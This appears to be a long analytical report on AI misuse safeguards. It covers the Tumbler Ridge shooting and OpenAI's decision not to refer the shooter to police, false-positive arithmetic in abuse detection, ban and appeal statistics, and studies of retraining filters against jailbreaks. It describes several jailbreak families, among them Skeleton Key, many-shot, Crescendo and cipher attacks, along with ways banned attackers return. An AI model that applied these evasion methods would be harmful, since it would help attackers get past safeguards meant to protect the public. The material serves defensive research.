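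Buying access from criminals is also risky. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their passwords. Other resellers keep and sell their customers' conversations. A company collecting training data can absorb such losses, but a person planning an attack would be leaving a record of the plan with strangers and may not be able to tell a bad answer from a good one.

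Bans may also frighten an individual more than a company. DeepSeek's staff in China have little to fear when an American developer closes an account. A lone attacker might take a ban as a sign that the police will come next, particularly if the developer is known to report serious cases. This fear does not stop everyone. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account after OpenAI banned the first.

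A lone attacker can keep his progress after a ban almost as well as the companies could. He can copy each day's answers into a file without staff or a proxy network. This puts him in the second row of the table, where the project takes 63 to 82 days instead of 11 to 14 years.

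## OpenAI's ban of the Tumbler Ridge shooter and the second account

In June 2025 OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, from ChatGPT because of conversations about violence. It did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in the town and then herself. She had also used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police named her.

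### From the first flag to the second account

OpenAI explained the ban most fully in a letter that its vice-president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), sent to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" in what it could read at the time.

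O'Leary gives only the month of the ban, so the attack could have come anywhere from 225 to 254 days later. Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old stepbrother at home, and five children and an education assistant at the secondary school. The number of injured is 25 in WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) and 27 in FOX 13 Seattle's *WA man arrested for assisting in deadly B.C., Canada school shooting* (2026).

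OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban on 20 February, and O'Leary revealed the second account in her letter six days later. She wrote that OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who try to return, but it had missed the shooter.

O'Leary does not say when Van Rootselaar opened the second account. OpenAI either missed a spare account she already had in June 2025 or failed to recognise her as a returning user when she opened one later. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that she moved to the second account quickly after the ban and kept using ChatGPT until February 2026. The magazine relies on chat records its reporter reviewed and on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not answer its questions. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on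 Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) had already noted that the magazine's September report did not disclose its sources.

If Mother Jones is right, the ban delayed Van Rootselaar very little. The magazine also reports that she kept discussing violence in her later conversations. If so, OpenAI could have noticed her either by linking the two accounts or by flagging the second for its content, as it had flagged the first.

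### The disputed decision not to call the police

OpenAI agrees that its staff considered a referral, but how they reached their decision is less clear. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that victims' families, survivors and others who have sued OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting Canadian authorities.

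Some plaintiffs also allege that company leaders vetoed the recommendation, and that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, as calling it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon's reply leaves open whether someone else overruled the reviewers.

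A lower threshold might have led to a referral if the reviewers applied OpenAI's threshold and found the case below it. But if they thought the case serious enough to refer and managers overruled them, lowering the threshold would not be enough, because managers could overrule the next recommendation too.

### Why a test of imminence fails early warnings

OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 required planning that was both credible and imminent. An attack more than seven months away is hard to call imminent, even for a reviewer who believes it will happen.

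Suppose a person plans an attack for 240 days, and a monitor is equally likely to flag them on any of those days. Reviewers who refer only attacks due within 30 days would refer one in eight such people, even if they could predict the date perfectly. With a 120-day limit, they would refer half. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a conflict in the argument from quick response. That argument is most convincing for slow projects, yet an imminence test rules out a referral while plenty of time remains.

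By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals. They now recognise that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing a target, a method and a time with ChatGPT. Experts in mental health and behaviour help OpenAI assess difficult cases, and the company has promised the Canadian police a direct point of contact. The criteria still require a risk of imminent violence, but O'Leary writes that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

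That judgement is easy to make now that the shooter is known to have killed eight people. OpenAI could test the new rules more fairly by mixing the shooter's conversations with similar ones from other banned users and giving them to reviewers who don't know the outcomes. The test would also show how many of the other users the reviewers would report.

O'Leary wrote her letter 16 days after the attack and dated the work with outside experts to "several months" earlier, so OpenAI had probably begun to revise its criteria before the attack. If it had finished in time and applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have reported Van Rootselaar before February. O'Leary does not mention any review of old bans, and without one, a new threshold does not affect people the company has already assessed.

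### Closing an account and stopping a person

A company may ban a user to stop its service from contributing to a harm, to keep the person from returning, or to prevent the harm itself. A ban can achieve the first aim without achieving the other two.

| Aim | What it takes | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| End the service's part | The person gets no more help from the service | The ban ended use of one account, but she used another |
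| Prevent a return | The company recognises a new or spare account | OpenAI found the second account after the attack |
| Prevent the harm | The person gives up, or someone stops them | Eight people died |

If Van Rootselaar had moved to another company's chatbot in June, OpenAI would have achieved the first two aims, and the attack might have happened anyway. American prosecutors allege that much of the planning took place elsewhere. In October 2026 they charged James Cody Bryant, of Washington state, with conspiracy to murder, alleging that he discussed the plan with Van Rootselaar on the messaging platform Discord from around August 2025, after the ban. KSL's *US resident arrested in connection with Canada's Tumbler Ridge school shooting* reports that Bryant's alleged help included advice and a little over $100. Bryant has pleaded not guilty. According to Mother Jones, the court documents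 do not mention ChatGPT.

None of this shows that ChatGPT caused the attack, or that closing the second account would have prevented it. The example safety case concerns novices whom an assistant makes more dangerous, but a person who already has guns may not need an assistant's help. A company can probably do more to stop that person by acting on what it knows about them than by denying them access, which is all a ban does.

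In the invented 60-day project, six bans that each delayed the attacker by 3 days reduced the share of attackers who finish by 26 percent. Suppose the developer also reports the attacker to the police at each ban, and each report has a 10 percent chance of leading them to end the project. The attacker's chance of getting through all six reports is then 0.9^6, or 0.53, so the reports alone would reduce the share who finish by 47 percent. Bans and reports together would reduce it by 61 percent.

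This assumes that each report has an independent chance of success. Police who found no grounds to act on the first report might give the second less attention, although resuming the same plans after a ban is itself new evidence. The police must also be able to find the attacker, and if he uses accounts bought in other people's names, the reports may lead them to the wrong person.

A developer that can link a person's accounts could tell the police about the whole history. In its letter, OpenAI promised to improve its detection of returning users, prioritize the most dangerous, and periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems. Prioritizing makes sense because staff can check weak matches by hand for a few people banned over violence, but not for every spammer. By April 2026, OpenAI said it had improved its detection of repeat violators, but it gave no figure for how many banned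 users still return unnoticed. Outsiders would need that figure to judge the improvement.

### Governments, courts and sealed conversations

Solomon called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 23 February, according to meadowlakeNOW's *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026). Several federal ministers met them the next day. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports.

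British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, alleging negligence and an unsafe product. It argues that the company could have prevented the shooting by telling the police, and it wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Families had filed the first suits in April, and by November there were 41, including the province's.

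On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss them all. McIntyre reports that they argued that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech in the United States, protects conversations with chatbots, and that they had no duty to warn the police. They also want to keep thousands of Van Rootselaar's messages sealed. Those messages and OpenAI's internal review records could show when she began to use the second account and what information the reviewers had when they decided. British Columbia's government has not been able to check either point. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province complained that the company would not hand over the conversations.

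British Columbia's privacy commissioner also opened an investigation in June 2026 and in September ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company has asked a court to review the order. The investigation concerns ChatGPT's use of personal information and whether its answers could influence behaviour, so it may not settle whether OpenAI should have called the police. The RCMP has withheld details of the weapons because of "ongoing court processes in Canada".

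The province's position may also change. Voters defeated its government in the autumn, and on 19 November the departing attorney general, Niki Sharma, urged the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to continue the lawsuit. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) adds that she wants the new government to keep pressing Ottawa for AI-related changes to the Criminal Code. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, argues that laws restricting access to chatbots would still leave unspecified what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour.

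### Whether companies should report more users

The case for reporting more people is that a warning might have allowed the police to intervene. A call in June 2025 would have given them more than seven months to look into Van Rootselaar. Nobody can show that they would have stopped her, but because OpenAI decided not to call, they had no chance to act on what its reviewers had read. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares the company to a psychotherapist, who under California case law must protect people whom a patient threatens. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar.

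OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Several specialists also doubt the comparison with therapists. In *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026), Bryan Choi of the University of Colorado Boulder says that current law does not recognise the same "special relationship" between a chatbot and its user. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University points out that therapists answer to a professional body and are trained to assess threats, while AI companies lack that accountability and expertise. She also warns that biased monitoring could flag members of minority groups more often.

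Compulsory monitoring of private chats also raises privacy objections, and the civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes argues that it could violate constitutional rights. A wrongful report can do more damage than a wrongful ban, since it brings the police to someone who may only have been writing a crime novel. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says that current technology cannot reliably distinguish a novelist from someone planning a murder. He thinks a company can recognise a credible threat only from behaviour across several sessions. If he is right, better threat assessment would require more surveillance of everyone. Because so few users are dangerous, even a careful system would report many harmless ones.

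People who fear a report may also stop confiding in a chatbot or switch to one with less monitoring. Suppose a service has 100 dangerous users and reports 20 of them. If it lowers its threshold enough to report 40 percent, but half of the dangerous users leave because of the new policy, it still reports only 20. Van Rootselaar apparently returned to the service that had banned her, but OpenAI had not reported her, so her return is only weak evidence that users would stay if they expected the police to learn of their conversations.

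One proposal would take part of the decision away from the companies. CIPPIC describes talks between Solomon and Altman in February about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to tell the police. These experts could apply one standard to every company and would have no corporate reputation to protect, but more people would read private conversations. Their review would also delay any report to the police. A week's delay would have mattered little in June 2025, but it would be far too long if a user planned to attack that weekend.

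## Wrongly flagged users and the arithmetic of rare misuse

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first programming model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. As a precaution, classifiers would send requests that looked risky to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Within a week, programmers were complaining that the system had flagged them by mistake. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying user published a log from 12 February that showed GPT-5.2 answering instead of the newer model. The user had checked only because the service had become slower and felt different. In the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* on OpenAI's own forum, another user accused the company of locking people out with "false triggers".

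OpenAI did not say how many people this affected, though it expected its measures to touch "a very small portion of traffic". The cause is unconfirmed. In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, a commenter wrote that a bug had flagged the wrong people and that OpenAI seemed to have fixed it. The commenter gave no evidence for either claim, and the OpenAI announcement they quoted does not mention a bug.

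Even if OpenAI did fix something in February, false flags continued. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) lists complaints from as late as April, including one from a user who was cleaning up their own program's interface code and another from a user preparing a machine-learning model for a competition. OpenAI's collaborators thanked the first user and said the report would help them tune the classifier.

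A case from October is more serious for the user but harder to judge. OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher who goes by log4j, about two days after the researcher described taking full control of their own Samsung television. The Vietnamese outlet CafeF, in *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026), reports that OpenAI cited "Cyber Abuse" in its email and offered an appeal, but did not say what the researcher had done. Log4j denies using OpenAI's models to find or exploit weaknesses, and describes the work as reverse engineering, or taking finished software apart to see how it works.

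The ban may have had nothing to do with the television. Log4j's post about losing the account did not mention it, and by 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed which activity it had flagged, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ban was a mistake or a correct application of strict rules.

### One attacker in a million accounts

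Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false flags when abusers are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million accounts and 100 of them belong to attackers. Its detector catches 95 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. It flags 95 attackers and about 100,000 harmless users, so about one flag in 1,050 is correct.

For a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are correct is

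*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Improving the detection rate hardly changes this share. Catching all 100 attackers would raise it from 0.095 to 0.1 percent, while wrongly flagging a tenth as many harmless users would raise it to 0.94 percent.

Around 2000, the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, which searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. In his example, 20 log records in a million came from attacks. Even a detector that caught every one of them would have to wrongly flag no more than one harmless record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

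The same arithmetic applies to the scoring scheme for spread-out misuse, which sent an account for review at 10 points, a ratio of 1,024 to 1. If only one account in a million belongs to an attacker, an account with that score has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an attacker's. The odds would be even at 20 points.

A second check can help a great deal. Suppose it also catches 95 percent of attackers, wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless users, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. About 90 attackers and 1,000 harmless users remain flagged, so about 8 percent of those flagged are attackers. That might justify having a person read the conversations. Banning everyone on the list would still mean about 11 wrongful bans for each correct one.

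### When both checks make the same mistake

The improvement depends on the two checks making independent errors, which is hard to achieve when both read the same text. A penetration tester, who is paid to break into clients' systems, may look like a criminal to both classifiers and a human reviewer. The next table shows a hypothetical second check that always repeats some of the first one's false flags and wrongly upholds 1 percent of the rest, but still catches 95 percent of the attackers referred to it.

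| False flags that the second check always repeats | Harmless users still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1% | 1,990 | 4.3% |
| 5% | 5,950 | 1.5% |
| 20% | 20,800 | 0.4% |
| All | 100,000 | 0.1% |

If the two checks share even 1 percent of their errors, the number of wrongly flagged users almost doubles.

OpenAI monitored GPT-5.3-Codex in two stages, as it had ChatGPT Agent, but this time for cybersecurity questions, according to the blogger thezvi in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The first monitor is bound to send the second many conversations from security professionals, students and programmers who work on login systems. A developer that measured the second monitor's error rate on ordinary users would learn little about how often it wrongly flags these people. A second check would work better with evidence from outside the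 conversation, such as a verified employer or a complaint from a victim.

Test results can hide the problem because a test set usually contains a far higher share of misuse than real traffic does. In OpenAI's 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent on difficult biology examples, the slower monitor caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous content, and 64.7 percent of its flags were correct. If we assume that half the examples were dangerous, the monitor must have wrongly flagged 46 percent of the harmless ones. With the same error rates and one dangerous example in a hundred, fewer than 2 percent of its flags would have been correct. Everyday conversations would be easier to clear than these examples, but the 64.7 percent figure is of little use for judging performance on real traffic unless we know what share of the test examples were dangerous.

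### What the published counts can and cannot show

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of bans, appeals and reversals. The latest totals, in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), cover January to June 2026. The earliest row below comes from its *Platform Security* (2025). For late 2025, the number of bans comes directly from Anthropic, while the numbers of appeals and reversals come from the campaign group No AI Lockout, which copied them from Anthropic's page.

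| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals. Between late 2025 and early 2026, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals rose about 25-fold. Appeals also succeeded more often, which might mean that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026 or that it became more willing to correct them. Some of the reversals may also be of bans from an earlier period.

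Dividing 42,000 reversals by 11.4 million bans gives 0.37 percent, which could at best estimate the share of bans that were wrong. The false-positive rate is instead the share of harmless users whom the company wrongly bans. Calculating it requires the total number of harmless users, banned or not, which Anthropic's page does not give.

Successful appeals are a poor estimate of how many accounts Anthropic wrongly banned, because only about 3.5 percent of banned users appealed. If wrongful bans were as common among those who did not appeal as among those who did, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts in six months. That is probably too high, since people who believe they are innocent have more reason to appeal, and an operator with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to defend each one. But a user who has lost a free account may not bother to appeal, and reviewers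 can reject a good appeal or accept a bad one. The true number is therefore very uncertain, and even the 42,000 reversed bans are a minimum only if every reversal was right.

Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons other than misuse, including breaking its commercial terms and using Claude from a country it does not serve, and it does not break down its totals by reason. Closing the account of a student in an unsupported country may be correct under the rules without reducing the risk of an attack. One operator can also run thousands of accounts, as the model-copying campaigns showed, so the total of 11.4 million bans is not a count of individual abusers.

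OpenAI offers no comparable totals, and CafeF reports that the company has published no figures on bans like log4j's. Its threat reports count operations instead. CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* reports that OpenAI has studied 30 influence operations since early 2024. One operation can involve many accounts, and none of these cases shows how often OpenAI bans someone by mistake.

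A developer could measure how often it bans users wrongly by having new reviewers examine a random sample of banned accounts, whether or not the users had appealed. If 30 of 1,000 bans proved to be mistakes, about 3 percent of its bans would be wrong. To find missed attackers, it would also need to sample accounts it had not flagged, but if only one account in a million belonged to an attacker, that sample would probably contain none. Staged misuse by hired testers, which could also measure detection times, would be more useful for estimating how often the developer misses attackers.

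### How false flags slow the response

False positives weaken the safety argument, although people usually treat them as a harm to customers to be weighed against safety. One reason is that they lengthen the review queue, so an attacker's account waits longer to be reviewed.

Suppose a developer has 50 reviewers who each spend 10 minutes on a flag and work eight hours a day. They can clear 2,400 flags a day. The first detector's 100,000 flags would take them 42 days to review, and an attacker at a random place in the queue would be reviewed after 21 days on average. The independent second check would leave about 1,090 flags, less than half a day's work.

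In the invented 60-day project, this delay would mean that each ban came after 31 days of use instead of 10. The attacker would lose about two accounts instead of six, and about 6 days instead of 18. With the same assumptions about patience as before, bans would deter 9 percent of attackers who would otherwise have finished, compared with 26 percent without the queue, even though the detector is just as accurate.

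Reviewers could take the most suspicious cases first, which would help them catch careless attackers. A careful attacker's requests look almost ordinary, so his case would be near the back of the queue. If more than 2,400 flags kept arriving each day, reviewers might never get to it.

A developer with such a queue will be under pressure to flag fewer people. Suppose it makes its detector less sensitive, so that it wrongly flags only 0.01 percent of harmless users but catches 70 percent of attackers. The queue shrinks from 100,000 to about 10,000, while the number of attackers it misses rises from 5 to 30. A safety case that still used the 95 percent detection rate from the original test would understate the number of missed attackers by a factor of six. The safety case should use the detection rate at the detector's current setting, which the company may change in response to customer complaints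 long after the test.

Wrong flags also take tools away from people who fix security weaknesses. Since February, OpenAI has tried to limit this with Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security workers prove who they are and keep using the stronger models (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Vaughan thinks security teams would find the programming tool effectively unusable for audits without the scheme. But the user who posted the log in February later reported that the rerouting had returned, even though they had verified their identity.

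The gap between vetted and ordinary users has since become very wide. In August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to defenders it had approved. According to CafeF, this model completed 95 percent of advanced security requests in OpenAI's own test, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent. Defenders who apply for access may be refused. If a defender is refused and an attacker gets similar help through a jailbreak or a bought account, the safeguards have made the attacker relatively stronger. A risk model that counts only the attacks AI made easier omits the repairs that AI safeguards prevented.

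Some users will leave instead. Log4j began buying computers to run AI models at home about two weeks before the ban, partly because OpenAI's restrictions kept interrupting the work, and bought three more afterwards. Few people can do this, and log4j advised against it for anyone without $50,000 to $100,000 to spare. But if many honest users left, the developer's statistics would improve even though the detector caught the same attackers. If half the harmless users in the example left, the detector would wrongly flag 50,000 people instead of 100,000, and the share of correct flags would double.

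### Matching the response to the doubt

Since most flags are wrong, a developer has good reason to start with a response that does little damage to an innocent person.

| Response | What an innocent user loses | How the user can put it right | Effect on an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one answer | One answer | Rephrase the request | Shows him which request failed |
| Use a weaker model | Quality and speed, perhaps without noticing | Report the error | Reduces the help he gets, and may not alert him |
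| Ask for identification | Time and privacy | Complete the check | Makes him find another person's identity |
| Suspend the account | Access until the company restores it | Wait or appeal | Delays and warns him |
| Ban the account | The account, and perhaps money and unfinished work | Appeal | Makes him get a replacement |

Wrongly blocking an answer does the least damage per mistake, but it can happen very often. Anthropic accepted many such mistakes when it set a wide blocking margin for Claude Fable 5. At the most damaging end, the user log4j reports losing an account and about $500.

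Rerouting users to a weaker model without telling them works better against attackers, but the secrecy also does more harm to honest users. A programmer who doesn't know about the switch may trust worse code. One Hacker News commenter called it theft to charge for the better model and supply another. OpenAI decided to notify users in its programming tool and to show in the logs which model responded, though attackers who read the logs will also learn of the switch.

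Kiến Thức lists failure to complete an identity check as one reason OpenAI may disable an account, so an honest person who refuses to hand over documents may be banned.

A rough calculation shows why the choice between banning and rerouting a flagged user should depend on how strong the evidence is. Suppose a wrongful ban does 100 units of harm and a wrongful rerouting does 1, while banning an attacker prevents 10,000 units and rerouting one prevents 5,000.

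- If the developer bans everyone whom the first detector flags, it prevents 950,000 units of harm and does 10 million.
- If it reroutes them instead, it prevents 475,000 and does 100,000.
- If it bans only those whom an independent second check also flags, it prevents about 900,000 and does 100,000.

With the second check, bans are clearly worthwhile. But if the two checks share 20 percent of their false flags, the wrongful bans do about 2.1 million units of harm, and the developer would do better to keep rerouting. These results depend on how much harm an attacker could do. If each attacker could cause a million units of harm, banning everyone after the first flag would prevent far more harm than it caused. A company that fears a biological attack can therefore justify many more wrongful bans than one worried about spam, provided its estimate of the harm is sound.

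Heavy users face an extra risk when a company judges accounts by single requests. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. A programmer who sends 1,000 requests has a 9.5 percent chance of at least one false flag. If the company acts against an account only after three flags, the chance that it acts against this programmer falls to about 1 in 6,500, but only if the errors are independent. They are not independent for someone who writes login code all day and triggers the same false flag repeatedly.

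OpenAI can reroute all of an account's requests, and Vaughan reports that repeated flags may lead to this. OpenAI said it planned to move most of its checks from accounts to single requests, so that a wrongly flagged programmer would not have all their other work restricted. A developer could still detect misuse spread across many requests by using an account's history to decide whom to investigate, while restricting only the requests that look dangerous until someone has reviewed the case.

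### Appeals, and who has a right to one

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that a user whose Claude account is banned can appeal by logging in and filling in a form. OpenAI users can appeal through a link in the company's email or a form on its website. According to Kiến Thức, the companies have published no uniform deadline for answering appeals. CafeF quotes one user who reported getting a standard rejection in less than an hour, and another who reported getting an account back about 20 minutes after appealing several times. Nobody has verified either story.

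Appeals work best when the company knows it has made a mistake. In June 2026 OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts, cutting off access to ChatGPT and its programming tool, and then restored them. The monitoring service IsDown, in *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), gives two different durations for the incident, 2.8 hours and about 17 hours. But when a classifier misjudges a single user, that user must persuade a reviewer, often without knowing which conversation to explain.

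Companies have a reason to keep their explanations for bans vague, since an attacker who learned what gave him away could avoid it next time. But a vague explanation also makes it hard for an innocent user to contest the ban. A company could compromise by giving the date and general subject of the flagged work while keeping the detection method secret.

Waiting for an appeal tempts honest users to open a second account. Kiến Thức warns that this may break the rules and damage the appeal. It also means that a company's count of banned users who return will mix wrongly banned people with actual abusers.

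Measures that protect wrongly banned users can also help attackers. Anthropic lets people on its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans export their data after a ban for breaking its usage policy. This may preserve months of work for a researcher banned by mistake. But it also lets an attacker retrieve conversations he had not yet copied, so the ban sets him back less.

Some users have rights under European law and don't have to rely only on the company's goodwill. When a service that hosts users' content suspends or closes an account over that content, the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to explain why, including what facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. Larger platforms that also distribute users' content to the public must offer a free complaints procedure in which software alone may not decide the outcome. Their users can also take a dispute to an independent body. If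 the Act covered the service, an email that gave only "Cyber Abuse" as the reason would probably not meet the duty to explain.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act, but its overview does not list them. The Act's stronger complaint rights may not apply to private conversations, because these are not distributed to the public. The report also excludes companies that use Claude through their own software. Its enforcement data have the same limits, so readers cannot use them to find the error rate missing from Anthropic's global totals.

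The EU's data protection law covers private conversations too. It restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and it often entitles that person to human review. A freelance programmer who loses access to a tool they use for work might be able to rely on this law, but someone who used a chatbot for recipes would have a much weaker case.

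## Experiments in retraining filters on newly found jailbreaks

Unlike a ban, a patch changes the filter for every user, so its value depends on which prompts the new filter stops. It might stop only the reported prompt, all prompts that use the same trick, or even prompts that use tricks nobody has tried yet.

In the hypothetical 60-day project, if attackers need seven hours to find each new jailbreak, daily patches deter 58 percent of those who would otherwise have finished. If each patch stops only the reported prompt and attackers can reword it in ten minutes, the 60 patches add ten hours of work in total and deter about 2 percent.

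### A thousand imitations of one jailbreak

Attackers have publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, therefore proposed that developers watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly block others like them, instead of trying to build a filter that resists everything. Some of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which later tested the method internally. It has three steps:

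1. The developer finds a jailbreak that worked, after the model has already answered.
2. A language model summarises the trick and writes new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests.
3. The developer updates the filter with the original prompt, the imitations and a collection of harmless prompts.

The imitations are not always faithful. In one published example, a request for a bomb became a request for a device to warn neighbours of an emergency.

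Peng and colleagues tested the method on six families of jailbreak. They gave the defences examples of one form of each family, then attacked with both that form and a variant not included in the examples.

| Family | How it works | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another language model rewrites a prompt until it works | Also misspells or translates words and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
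| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer should begin |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Approaches the subject over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in a simple cipher or number code | Uses Morse code |

They compared five ways of using the examples:

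- Guard fine-tuning retrains the filter, which is itself a language model.
- Pattern matching has a language model write text patterns and blocks any prompt that fits one.
- The embedding method converts each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning and trains a simple classifier on them.
- Few-shot guarding shows the filter the five most similar known jailbreaks alongside each new prompt.
- The defence prompt adds a written reminder to the user's prompt before the main model reads it.

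Given one example from each family, guard fine-tuning cut the success rate of the seen attacks more than 240-fold and of the unseen variants more than 15-fold. Pattern matching also cut the success rate of the seen attacks more than 15-fold, but it and the embedding method lost much more of their effect on the variants. A pattern describes particular wording, so an attacker can often get past it by rephrasing.

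The imitations account for much of the success. Without them, the retrained filter let through 12 percent of attacks, counting both the attack forms it had seen and their variants. With 1,000 attempted imitations per family, it let through about 1.3 percent. Using a stronger model to write the imitations helped less consistently.

This is good evidence that a patch can stop a family of jailbreaks, though some of the variants closely resembled the originals. The many-shot variant, for example, only made the prompt longer. Every variant also belonged to a family that the filter had trained on, so the benchmark does not test whether the filter can stop a new one.

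All five defences refused more harmless requests than before, by a margin that Peng and colleagues considered acceptable. Guard fine-tuning added the fewest refusals, but its harmless training prompts and the test prompts both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, which probably improved its result. WildChat had also been filtered for inappropriate content, which may have removed some of the borderline questions that cause the most trouble for honest users.

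A 15-fold fall in the success rate does not by itself stop a patient attacker, because he can try again. Suppose half of his attempts used to work and now only one in 30 does. He needs 30 attempts on average instead of 2, which might take him an afternoon. But each failure gives the developer a chance to notice him. If 5 percent of failed attempts lead to a ban, his chance of succeeding before he is banned falls from 95 to 41 percent. A patch can therefore make bans more effective even when it doesn't block every attack. These figures are invented and assume that attempts are independent. An attacker who finds a weakness in the filter can use it repeatedly.

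### A detector that labels its own training data

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures how a filter is affected as attackers change their methods over months, which a single round of patching can't show. It uses about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people voted for jailbreaks that worked. The votes showed when each jailbreak was popular, but not how often people used it. Piet and colleagues therefore simulated usage by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, half the draws represented novices, who were more likely to pick a jailbreak the more votes it had. The rest represented experienced users, who favoured the jailbreaks gaining votes fastest. About 900 more dated jailbreaks came mainly from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing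 sites.

A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Paying people to label every new prompt would be too expensive, so each week Piet and colleagues had the current detector label the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. They then retrained it on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct.

Over the whole period, weekly retraining on the detector's own labels caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of harmless prompts. Human labels did no better, and a detector that was never retrained caught 95.8 percent. The result depended heavily on how much human-labelled data the detector started with:

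| Retraining | Caught after a month of human labels (last month of data, 0.1% false positives) | Caught after a week of human labels (whole period, 0.3% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Weekly, own labels | 99.7% | 97.3% |
| Monthly, own labels | 99.7% | 95.6% |
| Every two months, own labels | – | 95.5% |
| Weekly, human labels | – | 99.8% |

Monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining when there was a month of human labels, but it was hardly better than no retraining when there was only a week of them.

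Self-labelling worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Suppose a detector recognises any jailbreak within 10 units of one it has trained on, and new jailbreaks move 3 units further away each week. If the developer retrains every week, the newest jailbreaks are close enough for the detector to label correctly, and training on those labels lets it recognise the next week's. If the developer waits four weeks, the newest are 12 units away, so the detector labels them harmless and then trains on the wrong labels.

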